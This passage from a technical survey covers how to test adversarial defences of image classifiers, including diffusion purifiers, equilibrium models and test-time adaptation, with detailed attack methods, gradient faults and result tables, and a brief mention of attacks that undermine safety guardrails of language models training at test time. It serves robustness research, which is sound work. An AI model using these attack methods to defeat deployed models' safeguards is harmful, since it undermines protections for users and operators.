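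Designers of other purifiers mostly relied on BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers a reason BPDA works badly here. Blurring and JPEG compression leave most images nearly unchanged, so the identity function approximates them well. It approximates a diffusion purifier poorly because the purifier makes large, structured changes even to clean images.

### Backpropagation against the path adjoint

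Lee and Kim tested whether the path adjoint had made DiffPure look too strong. They attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step. Backpropagating through 100 denoising steps did not fit into memory, so they used a *surrogate process*, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They backpropagated through this shorter process, which gives the exact gradient of a slightly different computation, and then tested the finished images on the full defence.

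They also attacked a variant of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise while denoising and takes only ten steps. All ten steps fit in memory, so here they could compare the path adjoint with exact backpropagation.

| Defence | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | path adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |
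| DiffPure, 100 steps | surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Variant, 10 steps | path adjoint | 10 | 70.47% |
| Variant, 10 steps | exact backpropagation | 10 | 35.96% |
| Variant, 10 steps | surrogate | 4 | 36.41% |

The ten-step variant gives the cleanest comparison because the defence, the attack and the number of steps are the same, and only the gradient calculation differs. Accuracy was 34.5 points higher when the attack used the path adjoint.

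The path adjoint is exact only if the software solves the continuous equation accurately, which a defence that takes ten coarse steps does not do. Reconstructing the path backwards can add more error. Lee and Kim attribute the weak attack to the numerical solver in general and do not measure these errors separately.

The four-step surrogate did almost as well as exact backpropagation on the variant, so an approximate gradient can be good enough. It did much worse on DiffPure itself, where its four steps approximated 100 random ones. Using the wrong denoising formula weakened the attack less. When Lee and Kim built the attack on a random denoiser and tested it on a deterministic one, or the reverse, accuracy was only about two to three points higher than with a matching attack.

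Lee and Kim also found direct backpropagation more effective against other defences. GDMP purifies each image four times and pulls the result back towards the submitted image at every denoising step, a technique called guidance. It kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate attack. ADP, an earlier purifier, takes at most eight steps, so they could differentiate it in full, and its accuracy fell from 66.91% to 33.48%. DISCO, which predicts the clean colour of each pixel with a network, fell from 47.18% to zero.

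A weak attack can also mislead a designer about which parts of a defence are useful. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with two versions of guidance. Under BPDA, accuracy was between 74% and 76% in all three cases, so guidance seemed harmless. Under the surrogate attack, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with the standard version and 6.9% with the other. Guidance made the model easier to attack, probably because it lets part of the perturbation survive the noise.

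Unlike a diffusion purifier, SODEF passes a classifier's internal features through a differential equation that should draw them to a stable point. The classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.69% without SODEF. With SODEF, it was 57.76% when the attack used the path adjoint and 49.28% when it used full backpropagation. The first result suggests that SODEF adds about four points of robustness, but the second shows that it removes at least four.

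Lee and Kim concluded that testers should backpropagate through the whole defence where possible and use a surrogate when memory runs out. They also recommended PGD over AutoAttack for these defences, because AutoAttack was weaker with the same gradients, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy. AutoAttack stops optimising an image once the model misclassifies it. If the defence is random, a single error may be due to chance, and the unfinished perturbation may fail in the final test. Kang and colleagues therefore keep optimising images after the model misclassifies them.

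The rule of copying the defence as closely as possible had one exception, the number of purifications. When the defence purified each image three times, an attack that differentiated through two purifications did better than one that differentiated through all three. Against five purifications, differentiating through three worked best. Longer random chains may give noisier gradients, so testers with enough compute should also try a surrogate with fewer purifications than the defence.

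### From surrogates to exact gradients

Checkpointing makes it possible to differentiate all 100 steps. Kang and colleagues store only the image after every step and recompute the rest during the backward pass. In their tests, ordinary backpropagation could not handle 30 diffusion steps, while checkpointing handled 1,000 with almost constant memory.

Kang and colleagues also add a term to the attack's loss. A purifier produces one series of noisy images as it adds noise and another as it removes it, and the extra term rewards differences between the two at the same noise level. They introduced it because gradients can vanish or explode over thousands of layers, whereas this term acts directly on the intermediate images.

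The attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from the original 70.64% to 46.88%. It lowered the accuracy of another purifier, which its designers had tested only with BPDA, from 75.00% to 54.69%. Attacks without gradients did badly, with Square Attack leaving the two purifiers at 82.81% and 81.68% accuracy. The comparison does not show how much the new loss contributed, because the attack differed from the earlier ones in more than one way.

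Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, dropped the extra loss. They ran ordinary PGD for 200 steps, with checkpointed gradients through the full process and 20 random purifications per step. This left DiffPure at 45.83%, while Lee and Kim's surrogate left it at 51.13% on the same larger classifier. Doubling the purifications gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so the attack had apparently stopped improving. The standard deviations were around one point, so the advantage over the surrogate is probably real, but it is far smaller than the surrogate's advantage over the path adjoint.

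Li and colleagues criticised the earlier evaluations as too weak and used their own test to support a new purifier, which they report to be 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on average. They also found that a deterministic denoiser had a robust accuracy of 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with a single step. The extra steps added no measurable robustness but made the gradient much harder to compute.

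Random denoising did somewhat better, with 45.83% at 100 steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests the effect of randomness by giving the attacker the random numbers that the defence will draw. The purifiers had little ability to remove a perturbation, and mostly depended on the attacker not knowing which way the random steps would go. This attacker knows more than the usual white-box rules allow, so the result explains where the robustness comes from but doesn't refute it.

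### Faults in the gradient code

The same work also reports an accuracy of 62.11% for DiffPure when attacked with checkpointed gradients, which should have been exact. An attack with exact gradients had apparently done 15 points worse than one with Lee and Kim's approximation. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined several implementations and concluded that their gradients were often wrong.

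One fault came from rounding, because the equation-solving library and the checkpointing code used different number formats for time. When the checkpointing code reran a step for the backward pass, it called the network with a slightly different time value. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error grew with the number of steps. At DiffPure's usual 100 steps, it was as large as the correct gradient, which is the same error a gradient of zero would have.

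Earlier code omitted part of the gradient for guided purifiers such as GDMP. The submitted image affects the result both as the starting point and through the guidance at every step, but the code accounted for only the first effect. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation software leaves out unless the programmer requests them. On the image that Kassis and colleagues examined, the resulting error was many times larger than the correct gradient.

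MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance, so software that leaves out the derivatives through the guidance finds no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included those derivatives and took a majority vote over 128 purifications, accuracy fell to 25.78%.

Another fault affected a surrogate. The code for DiffHammer, an attack discussed below, ran the purifier with small steps but computed the gradient as if it had taken larger ones, so the result was not the derivative of either computation. Although the step sizes differed only by a factor of two, the error on the image examined was again about as large as the correct gradient.

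Kassis and colleagues checked their code by comparing each image recomputed during the backward pass with the one stored during the forward pass, which it has to match exactly. They also fixed a source of tiny differences in the graphics card's calculations, though these had changed the gradient by less than 0.01%. Plain DiffPure only adds the fresh noise at each step, so the noise drops out of the derivative. If a purifier's guidance uses random numbers, the backward pass has to reuse the same ones.

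In more recent purifiers, the submitted image can affect the result through further routes. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes choosing the amount of noise for each image based on the size of the diffusion model's output for that image. An attacker who treats this amount as a constant ignores one of those routes.

Some of the reported gains from correcting the code are smaller than they look. With AutoAttack and a single final purification, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% for DiffPure using the corrected exact gradient, which they compare with 48.28% for the surrogate. The surrogate figure is Lee and Kim's average plus one standard deviation, and the average alone, 46.84%, is lower than 48.05%. The two tests used different images and attack settings, so they do not show which gradient is better.

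The exact gradient did produce a stronger attack in a direct comparison by Kassis and colleagues. With the same classifier and a majority vote over ten purifications, accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with the exact gradient, a difference of 11 of the 256 test images.

### What counts as breaking a random defence

A random purifier may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the measured accuracy depends on how many runs the tester makes and how they combine the results. If an altered image fools the model in 10% of runs, the model will be correct in 90% of single tests, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model instead purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, it will almost never misclassify that image.

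Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing a defence with a single run understates the danger from attackers who resubmit an image. They also criticised averaging the gradient over random runs, because runs that are hard to fool can pull the average in an unhelpful direction. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs.

Kassis and colleagues tested this and other attacks on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. They checked ten purified copies of each image at each of up to 100 attack steps. The strict count treats the attack as successful as soon as the model misclassifies any copy, while the majority count requires the majority vote over the ten copies to be wrong. "Plain attack" in the table means PGD for the older code and AutoAttack for the corrected code, so those two rows differ in the attack as well as the gradient.

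| Attack | DiffPure, strict | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, strict | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Plain attack, older gradient code | 36.91% | not measured | 31.05% | not measured |
| Plain attack, corrected gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack, corrected gradient | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer, older gradient code | 22.66% | not measured | 27.54% | not measured |
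| DiffHammer, corrected gradient | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

On both defences, BPDA did better than the plain attack run with the older code. A correctly applied crude approximation can therefore beat a faulty gradient that was supposed to be exact. Once the gradient was correct, the plain attack beat BPDA by a wide margin, up to 37 points under the majority count.

DiffAttack's special features made little difference after the correction. Its extra loss term gained nothing on DiffPure under a majority vote, and about two points on GDMP. On one ImageNet classifier with DiffPure, the plain attack was stronger, leaving 32.81% accuracy compared with 42.21% for DiffAttack. Kassis and colleagues also report that the original DiffAttack had still used the path adjoint against DiffPure, so it is even harder to explain why that attack did so well in its first tests.

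They reached a similar conclusion about DiffHammer, dismissing its lower figures under the strict count as random variation. But the difference on DiffPure, between 17.19% and 10.16%, is 18 images out of 256, more than chance would usually produce. Which attack works better may depend on the count. An attacker who needs only one error can benefit from concentrating on vulnerable runs, while an attacker who has to win a vote needs to fool a typical run, which averaging aims to do. On GDMP, DiffHammer was no better under the strict count and clearly worse under the majority count.

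With ten copies at each of 100 steps, the strict count gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances, so an image that fools the model in one run out of 1,000 would count as broken more often than not. This count suits a spam filter that lets people resubmit a message indefinitely. For a system that classifies each image once, a tester should choose the attacked image first and then estimate its error rate from many new purifications.

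Kassis and colleagues also attacked the majority vote with smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels at once, which the purifier's noise does not easily hide. This lowered accuracy to 3.13% or less on every combination of purifier and classifier. The attack constrains a measure of visual similarity instead of limiting each pixel's change to 8/255, so it doesn't refute a robustness claim made for that limit. But it shows that the purifiers offer little protection against other small changes, and such protection was one of the main arguments for purification over adversarial training.

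*TARO* (2026) reports the same for two other diffusion purifiers, which both fell to 0.0% under this attack. Its proposed purifier remained substantially more robust, including against images that had fooled one of the other two. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the record of earlier purifiers is a reason to wait for independent tests.

### The gradient and budget in current use

Researchers now broadly agree that the path adjoint is unsuitable for testing purifiers. Exact backpropagation with checkpointing is the standard to aim for, and the surrogate is still a common fallback. For example, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites Lee and Kim's evidence that the path adjoint overestimates robustness, and its attack uses fewer denoising steps.

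The perturbation budgets are usually the same as on the RobustBench leaderboard. A reasonable starting point for the attack is 200 PGD steps with 20 random purifications per step, since Lee and Kim chose those numbers and Li and colleagues found no benefit from doubling either. Kassis and colleagues consider ten purifications adequate for routine CIFAR-10 tests but recommend 64 to 128 where accuracy matters most. They found that the variation between repeated gradient estimates for one image kept falling until about 64 purifications.

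Testing these defences takes a lot of compute. With 200 attack steps, 20 purifications and 100 denoising steps, the attacker calls the diffusion network 400,000 times per image, not counting the backward passes. Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one graphics card for an experiment whose gradient passed through only 30 network calls. Running the purifications in parallel saves most of the time. Kassis and colleagues report that computing a gradient takes about 17 seconds with one purification and about 53 seconds with 128 in parallel, whereas running the 128 in sequence would take over half an hour.

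Researchers have not agreed on whether to use PGD or AutoAttack, or on how to count random errors, so two published figures for the same purifier may differ by 20 points or more without either being wrong. The tester should state the number of purifications used for the gradient, the number used for the final verdict, and the rule for combining them.

### Networks that solve for a fixed point

A *deep equilibrium model* replaces a stack of layers with a single layer $f$ and looks for an output that the layer leaves unchanged:

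$$z^*=f(z^*,x).$$

A solver finds $z^*$ anew for each input $x$, and the model classifies the input from $z^*$. This makes implicit differentiation the natural choice. For a loss $L$, the software solves one linear system for the adjoint at the solution, $u$, and uses it to compute the gradient with respect to the input:

$$u=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}u+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z},\qquad \nabla_x L=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}u.$$

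This gradient can be badly wrong if the solver has not reached a fixed point. For example, suppose a layer outputs a single number instead of many, with $f(z,x)=-1.2z+x$, and the solver starts at zero and applies $f$ eight times. The fixed point is $z^*=x/2.2$, so implicit differentiation gives a derivative of about $+0.45$. But each step moves the solver further from the fixed point. After eight steps, the output is about $-1.5x$, so the true derivative is about $-1.5$. An attacker who uses the implicit gradient will push the input in the wrong direction.

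Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found something similar in a CIFAR-10 network. They trained it adversarially with implicit gradients, allowing eight solver steps in the forward pass and seven for the adjoint. The solver never came near a fixed point. Applying the layer once more to any of its states produced a relative change of more than 75%.

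| Attack on the unconverged model (budget 8/255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.24% |
| PGD, implicit gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD, implicit gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD, unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square Attack | 5.95% |

The attack with the implicit gradient made the model slightly more accurate, and using a hundred times as many steps did not help. Unrolling worked much better but still missed most of the failures. The unrolled gradient in this test was an approximation. It treated the solver's last state as a constant and differentiated through a few further applications of the layer from there, so it left out the steps the solver had taken to reach that state.

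Square Attack showed that the equilibrium model had almost no robustness, although the same attack had barely worked against diffusion purifiers. A likely reason is that Square Attack decides whether to keep each change by comparing the model's scores. Random purification makes those scores unreliable, while the equilibrium model gives the same scores for a given input every time.

Yang and colleagues then examined models whose solvers did converge. One used 50 forward and 50 backward solver steps. The other used only eight forward steps, but they trained it with unrolled gradients, which seem to encourage convergence, and its relative error at the last state was 0.04. For these models they used an adjoint updated alongside the solver, which gives every intermediate state its own gradient estimate. They also tried an early-exit defence, in which the model classifies from an intermediate solver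 state instead of the last one. The figures are accuracies under 10-step PGD.

| Model and defence | State the attack targets | Adjoint gradient | Unrolled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, final state | final | 37.77% | 36.70% |
| 50 steps, early exit | final | 75.25% | 73.93% |
| 50 steps, early exit | intermediate | 12.44% | 18.24% |
| 8 steps, final state | final | 49.81% | 42.67% |
| 8 steps, early exit | intermediate | 39.19% | 29.38% |

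With 50 steps, the adjoint and unrolled gradients worked almost equally well against the final state, as expected in theory for a solver that has converged. The adjoint worked better against early exit in this model, so unrolling is not always better. In both cases, the choice of gradient mattered much less than attacking the right output. An attack on the final state left the early-exit defence, which never uses that state, at about 75%.

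In the eight-step model, the difference remained even though the solver converged. Unrolling was seven points stronger under PGD and 14 points stronger under AutoAttack, where it reduced accuracy to 37.27%, compared with 51.48% for the adjoint. The adjoint may have needed more updates, since an accurate fixed point does not guarantee an accurate solution of the linear system.

In their final comparison, Yang and colleagues conclude that equilibrium models are about as robust as ordinary networks of similar size. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the unconverged model. PGD took only ten steps, and AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, often left accuracy higher than PGD did. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to approximate gradients. If so, a better gradient might lower the measured accuracy further.

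Neural ODEs, networks whose internal state follows a differential equation, can have the same problem. Their solvers often adjust the step size automatically to keep the numerical error below a set tolerance. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a loose tolerance allowed gradient masking in adversarially trained neural ODEs.

For both equilibrium models and neural ODEs, a tester should record whether the solver converges on the attacked inputs, since it may converge on clean images and fail on altered ones. If it does not converge, the attack should differentiate through the steps the solver took, including its starting point and stopping rule. If it does, the attack can reasonably use an implicit gradient, once the tester has checked that the adjoint system has also converged.

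## Testing defences that adapt the model to the test inputs

Purifiers and equilibrium models run a new computation for every input but keep their weights fixed. Other defences update the classifier using the unlabelled inputs it is about to classify. Researchers call this test-time adaptation or transductive learning, and often use it to make models more robust to natural changes such as fog or camera noise. When it is used as a defence, the attacker supplies some of the data the model learns from.

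### Four ways to adapt

In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed DENT (defensive entropy minimisation). DENT adjusts only the scale and shift settings of a network's batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing through the network. In the strongest version, each image gets its own settings, and DENT adjusts them over six gradient steps to make the model's predictions more certain. A second term in the objective discourages the model from assigning a whole batch to a few classes. DENT resets the settings before the next batch. Wang and colleagues reported that DENT raised the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3%.

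Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) handles one input at a time. It finds the 1,024 most similar examples in a store of clean and adversarial training images, fine-tunes the model on them, and keeps the updated model for the next input.

Chen and colleagues tested both defences and added two of their own. One trains a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) from scratch on labelled clean images and the unlabelled attacked ones. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish the two groups using the first network's internal features, while the first is trained to produce features that prevent this. The aim is for what the first network learns about the clean images to hold for the attacked ones too. The other adversarially trains a new model with fresh random numbers whenever a batch arrives.

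### Is the response differentiable?

Let $X'$ be the altered batch, $y$ its correct labels and $D$ the labelled training data. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{X'}\ L_a\big(\theta^*(X'),X',y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(X')\in\arg\min_\theta\ L_d(\theta,D,X'),$$

with $X'$ kept within the perturbation budget. $L_a$ is the attacker's loss and $L_d$ the defender's. Because $X'$ appears on both levels, a batch that fools the current model may also teach the defence how to resist it.

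Chen and colleagues describe the response $\theta^*$ as far from differentiable, since it is the output of an optimisation algorithm. They also argue that BPDA does not apply, because learning is much more complex than the cleaning steps BPDA was designed for. This is too strong as a general statement. A finite number of smooth gradient steps has a derivative, and Wang and colleagues say explicitly that DENT's update does not cause non-differentiability. Suppose a defence takes one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ to lower the entropy $H$, so that $\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta H(\theta,X')$. Unrolling this step gives

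$$\frac{dL_a}{dX'}=\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial X'}-\eta\left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\theta\,\partial X'}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial\theta},$$

where the derivatives of $L_a$ are taken at $\theta'$. An attacker who treats the adapted weights as constant omits the second term.

RMC comes closer to the description. The submitted image affects the fine-tuned model only by determining which training examples the defence selects. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that selection, and therefore the model, unchanged. The derivative of the response is zero almost everywhere, so unrolling the fine-tuning would add nothing to the direct term. For DANN the derivative exists in principle, but computing it would require a metagradient through 100 passes over the training data.

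Private randomness makes DANN and retraining harder to attack. The defender draws the initial weights and other random numbers after the attacker has submitted the batch. The attacker can rehearse the defence with different random numbers, but the rehearsal produces a different model from the one that will classify the images. Even an exact gradient through one rehearsal may be misleading, so the attacker has to find changes to the images that work across many rehearsals. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, illustrates this with randomised smoothing, which classifies several noisy copies of an input and combines the results. If there are few copies, an attacker who knows the noise can easily defeat the defence. DENT's update is deterministic, so a white-box attacker who controls the batch can rehearse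 it exactly.

### The fixed-point and greedy attacks

Chen and colleagues avoided differentiating the response. Their *fixed-point attack* works as follows:

1. Start with the defence's base model.
2. Freeze the current model and run PGD against it to alter the batch.
3. Give the altered batch to a rehearsal of the defence, which produces an updated model.
4. Measure the updated model's loss on that batch, then return to step 2 with the updated model.
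5. After the last round, submit the batch that caused the highest loss in step 4.

With only one round, this is a transfer attack from the static model.

The fixed-point attack can cycle without converging. Suppose an attacker can add stripes or dots to the images, and dots fool any model that has adapted to stripes, and vice versa. If the attack begins with stripes, the defence adapts to stripes. The attack then switches to dots, the defence adapts to dots, and the attack returns to stripes. In every round, the defence classifies the images with a model that has just adapted to the pattern they contain.

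The *greedy model space attack* changes step 2 so that PGD attacks all the models from earlier rounds together. In the example, it would have to look for a pattern that fools both the stripe-adapted and the dot-adapted model. One version raises the average loss over these models, and the other raises the loss of whichever model the batch currently fools least. Both approximate the problem

$$\max_{X'}\ \min_{\bar X\ \text{near}\ X'}\ L_a\big(\theta^*(\bar X),X',y\big),$$

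in which the batch must fool every model that the defence could have learned from a similar batch. The method relies on the fact that adversarial examples often transfer between models. It also needs more computation. With ten rounds of 100 PGD steps, the fixed-point attack computes 1,000 gradients per image and the averaging version 5,500.

Both attacks are adaptive because they use the defence's own learning procedure, but they are also heuristic. They account for the defence's response only by simulating it, and each gradient treats the models' weights as constants, so neither is a full hypergradient attack.

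### What the attacks found

All figures in the table are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The static model is the adversarially trained network without adaptation. The DENT row gives results for the first of the seven base models that Chen and colleagues list.

| Defence | Static model, AutoAttack | Transferred AutoAttack | Transferred PGD | Fixed-point | Greedy, average | Greedy, minimum |
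|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | 44.30% | 77.90% | 71.70% | 40.80% | 42.50% | 39.60% |
| DENT | 58.00% | 64.40% | 59.50% | 59.30% | 59.60% | 59.60% |
| DANN | 39.49% | 66.61% | 60.54% | 53.98% | 5.53% | 8.56% |
| Retraining | 45.29% | 72.12% | 59.05% | 58.64% | 54.12% | 57.77% |

The greedy attack's advantage over the fixed-point attack is clearest on DANN. The fixed-point attack left DANN with 53.98% accuracy, well above the adversarially trained network, while the averaging version of the greedy attack reduced it to 5.53%. A hypergradient could lower accuracy by at most another 5.53 points. The stronger version of the greedy attack varies, so a tester should run both. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DANN kept 79.37% accuracy under the averaging version and 6.17% under the minimum version.

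The fixed-point attack was enough to break RMC, as expected if the indirect term is zero almost everywhere. When Chen and colleagues applied RMC to a network without adversarial training, accuracy was 94.20% under transferred AutoAttack and 8.50% under the fixed-point attack. RMC reduced the robustness of the adversarially trained network. Over five repetitions, that network's accuracy averaged 43.6% without RMC and 39.0% with it under the minimum version of the greedy attack.

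Retraining was the only defence that remained clearly more robust than its static counterpart, at 54.12% compared with 45.29%. As far as the description shows, the new model is trained on the ordinary training set, not on the attacked images. If so, its weights do not depend on the attack, so there is no indirect term and a hypergradient would not help. The attacker has to fool a model whose weights are unknown, so the greedy attack averages over ten models trained with independent random numbers, much as EOT averages over random draws. Averaging over more models might lower the 54.12% further.

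The nine-point gain therefore seems to measure how much it helps to keep the final weights secret. White-box rules usually allow only secrets that the defender can easily replace, and adversarially training a network for every batch is not easy. The group's earlier paper reported a similar gain, from 41.06% to 53.53%, for a method that combined adversarial training with matching features between the training and test images, and fresh randomness may explain much of that gain too.

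### DENT and the missing gradient

When Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting DENT module, as DENT's designers had done, the first base model kept 78.80% accuracy. When they instead transferred images that AutoAttack had generated against the static model, accuracy fell to 64.40%. An attack on the whole of a deterministic defence should be at least as strong as one that ignores the adaptation, so the higher figure suggested that the direct attack was not working properly.

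Neither paper describes an attack whose gradient passes through DENT's six adaptation steps. Wang and colleagues say that DENT forces the attacker to rely on a "stale" gradient, because each change to the image is based on the previous adaptation and the model then adapts again. The gradient is stale only if the attacker treats the adapted settings as constants, since an attacker who unrolls the six steps can compute how the next adaptation will respond. Testers now differentiate through 100 steps in diffusion purifiers, far more than DENT's six.

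DENT's designers tried two adaptive attacks. In one, they ran AutoAttack on the static model and tested DENT on the resulting images. In the other, they mixed attacked images with clean ones to disturb the adaptation. Under the transfer attack, one adversarially trained model had 50.0% accuracy with DENT and 42.0% without it. Chen and colleagues also used a transfer attack, but a much stronger one based on PGD. For each image they ran PGD 14 times, five times towards any wrong answer and once towards each of the nine wrong classes, and kept the result that made the static model most confident in a wrong class. Such images suit an attack on DENT because minimising entropy tends to reinforce whichever class the model already favours.

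Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack is poorly suited to transfer because, by default, it returns the original image when it fails to fool the static model, so many of the "attacked" images are clean. It also stops at the first error, which weakens it here as it did against random purifiers. Against SODEF, the stable-point defence, transferred AutoAttack left 60.9% accuracy, while transferred PGD that always returned its altered image left 52.2%.

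Chen and colleagues tested DENT on seven base models, using 1,000 images. Under their strongest attack, its accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the corresponding static model's to 2.4 points above, a gain of at most 24 images. Their heuristic attacks removed nearly all of the claimed improvement, so rejecting that claim doesn't require an unrolled attack. An unrolled attack might still show that DENT makes a model less robust.

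Reordering the images did show this. Chen and colleagues let the attacker collect 256 images, sort them by label, and submit them in batches of 128, so each batch contained only about half of the ten classes. DENT's accuracy fell below the static model's on all seven base models, by 2.5 to 7.7 points, and dropped to 50.30% on the first. This is probably because DENT's second objective encourages predictions to spread over all ten classes, including those missing from the batch.

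### Nine more defences

Most of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested do not change the model's weights, but the same question applies: does the extra computation improve on the static model? In the table, PGD is the AutoAttack version, and RayS is a search that needs only the predicted label. The budget is 8/255 unless stated otherwise, and the last column gives the running time relative to the static model.

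| Defence and what it does | Attack | Reported | Retest | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: draws features to a stable point | PGD transferred from static model | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects activations (2/255) | PGD with BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD: raises the loss summed over all classes | Transferred PGD with BPDA and EOT | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
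| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the first prediction | RayS | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purifier: makes predictions on altered copies agree | PGD with BPDA, averaged over steps | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+: makes the image look clean to a second network, in one step | PGD through the defence | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier: does the same in ten steps | PGD with BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
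| Contrastive purifier: lowers a contrastive loss | PGD with BPDA and EOT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP: removes noise with a generative model | PGD with EOT through the defence | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

For closed-loop control, the designers had claimed about 50%, and 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original test.

Five of the static models were already robust. Adaptation improved none of them and weakened four, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The fifth defence, the anti-adversary, pushes the model towards the answer it has already chosen, so it should almost never change a decision. It appeared robust because it disrupted attacks that depend on confidence scores. PGD images transferred from the static model reduced the accuracy of both the static and adaptive versions to 63.7%, even lower than RayS did.

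Only two of the nine tests passed gradients through the defence's own steps. The large drop for ATLD+ does not show how much this helped, because its designers had tested it with images transferred from other models and its static model was itself weak against AutoAttack. ADP is better evidence, since its designers had already used PGD with EOT but had approximated the purifier's gradients with BPDA. However, the retest also changed the version of PGD and the amount of averaging. In other tests, carefully chosen approximate gradients worked well. Against the self-supervised purifier, Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushed the whole purification path towards an error. Against HD, they computed the attack on a version with five steps instead of 20.

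They found no single attack that worked best everywhere, and recommend that testers:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other models, keeping altered images that failed to fool the first model.
2. Use black-box attacks such as Square Attack and RayS to check that the defence is more robust than its static model.
3. Run strong white-box attacks on the whole defence where possible, with several losses and restarts.
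4. Try BPDA with different approximations, including intermediate steps, if gradients fail.
5. Average over randomness with EOT, or fix the random seed.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to beat the non-adaptive ones.

They also ask testers to weigh any gain against the extra computation.

### With and without the inner gradient

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) directly compares the two kinds of gradient. It uses a different threat model, in which the attacker adds a few malicious images to a batch of 200 and tries to change the model's prediction for someone else's unaltered image in the same batch. This would be impossible with a static model.

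Wu and colleagues attacked adaptation methods that recompute the mean and variance used in batch normalisation for each batch. Most of these methods then take one gradient step on the scale and shift parameters. Wu and colleagues wrote the attack as a bilevel problem and solved it with and without the gradient step. The version without the gradient step still differentiates through the mean and variance, so it captures that part of the response exactly.

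Including the gradient step made the attack take about ten times as long and hardly changed its success rate. Against TENT, which minimises entropy as DENT does, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded in 45.73% of CIFAR-10 trials without the step and 44.40% with it. Over 45 combinations of data set, adaptation method and number of malicious images, including the step raised the success rate in 17, lowered it in 21 and made no difference in seven. The largest difference was about 2.5 percentage points, and most were below one point.

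The gradient step probably mattered so little because its learning rate was only 0.001. A malicious image can affect the other images much more directly through the batch statistics. If it changes one of its internal signals by 20, the mean over 200 images immediately shifts by 0.1 for every image in the batch.

This result may not hold for DENT, which takes six steps with a learning rate of 0.006 and could therefore move each setting up to about 36 times as far. The simpler attack also depends on batch normalisation, and Wu and colleagues note that attacks on models without such layers have to include the gradient step. Because the simpler attack exploits only the batch statistics, it could make a method that also updates its settings look more robust than it is. They therefore tested countermeasures mostly on a method that adapts only those statistics.

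Their attack exposes a risk that robust accuracy on altered images does not measure. On ImageNet photographs with added corruption, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 changed the prediction for a chosen image to a chosen wrong class in at least 92.8% of trials, for all six adaptation methods. Those malicious images could contain any valid pixel values; when changes were limited to 8/255, the attack needed 32 malicious images to succeed almost every time. A tester should therefore also measure accuracy on unaltered images that share a batch with attacked ones.

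Researchers are still developing such attacks. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) combines a gradient for the attack with one for stealth, and prioritises the attack when the two conflict. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) uses a bilevel problem to formulate attacks on language models that train at test time, but mostly keeps the prompt fixed and leaves most of the joint optimisation to future work.

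## Testing learners through poisoned training data

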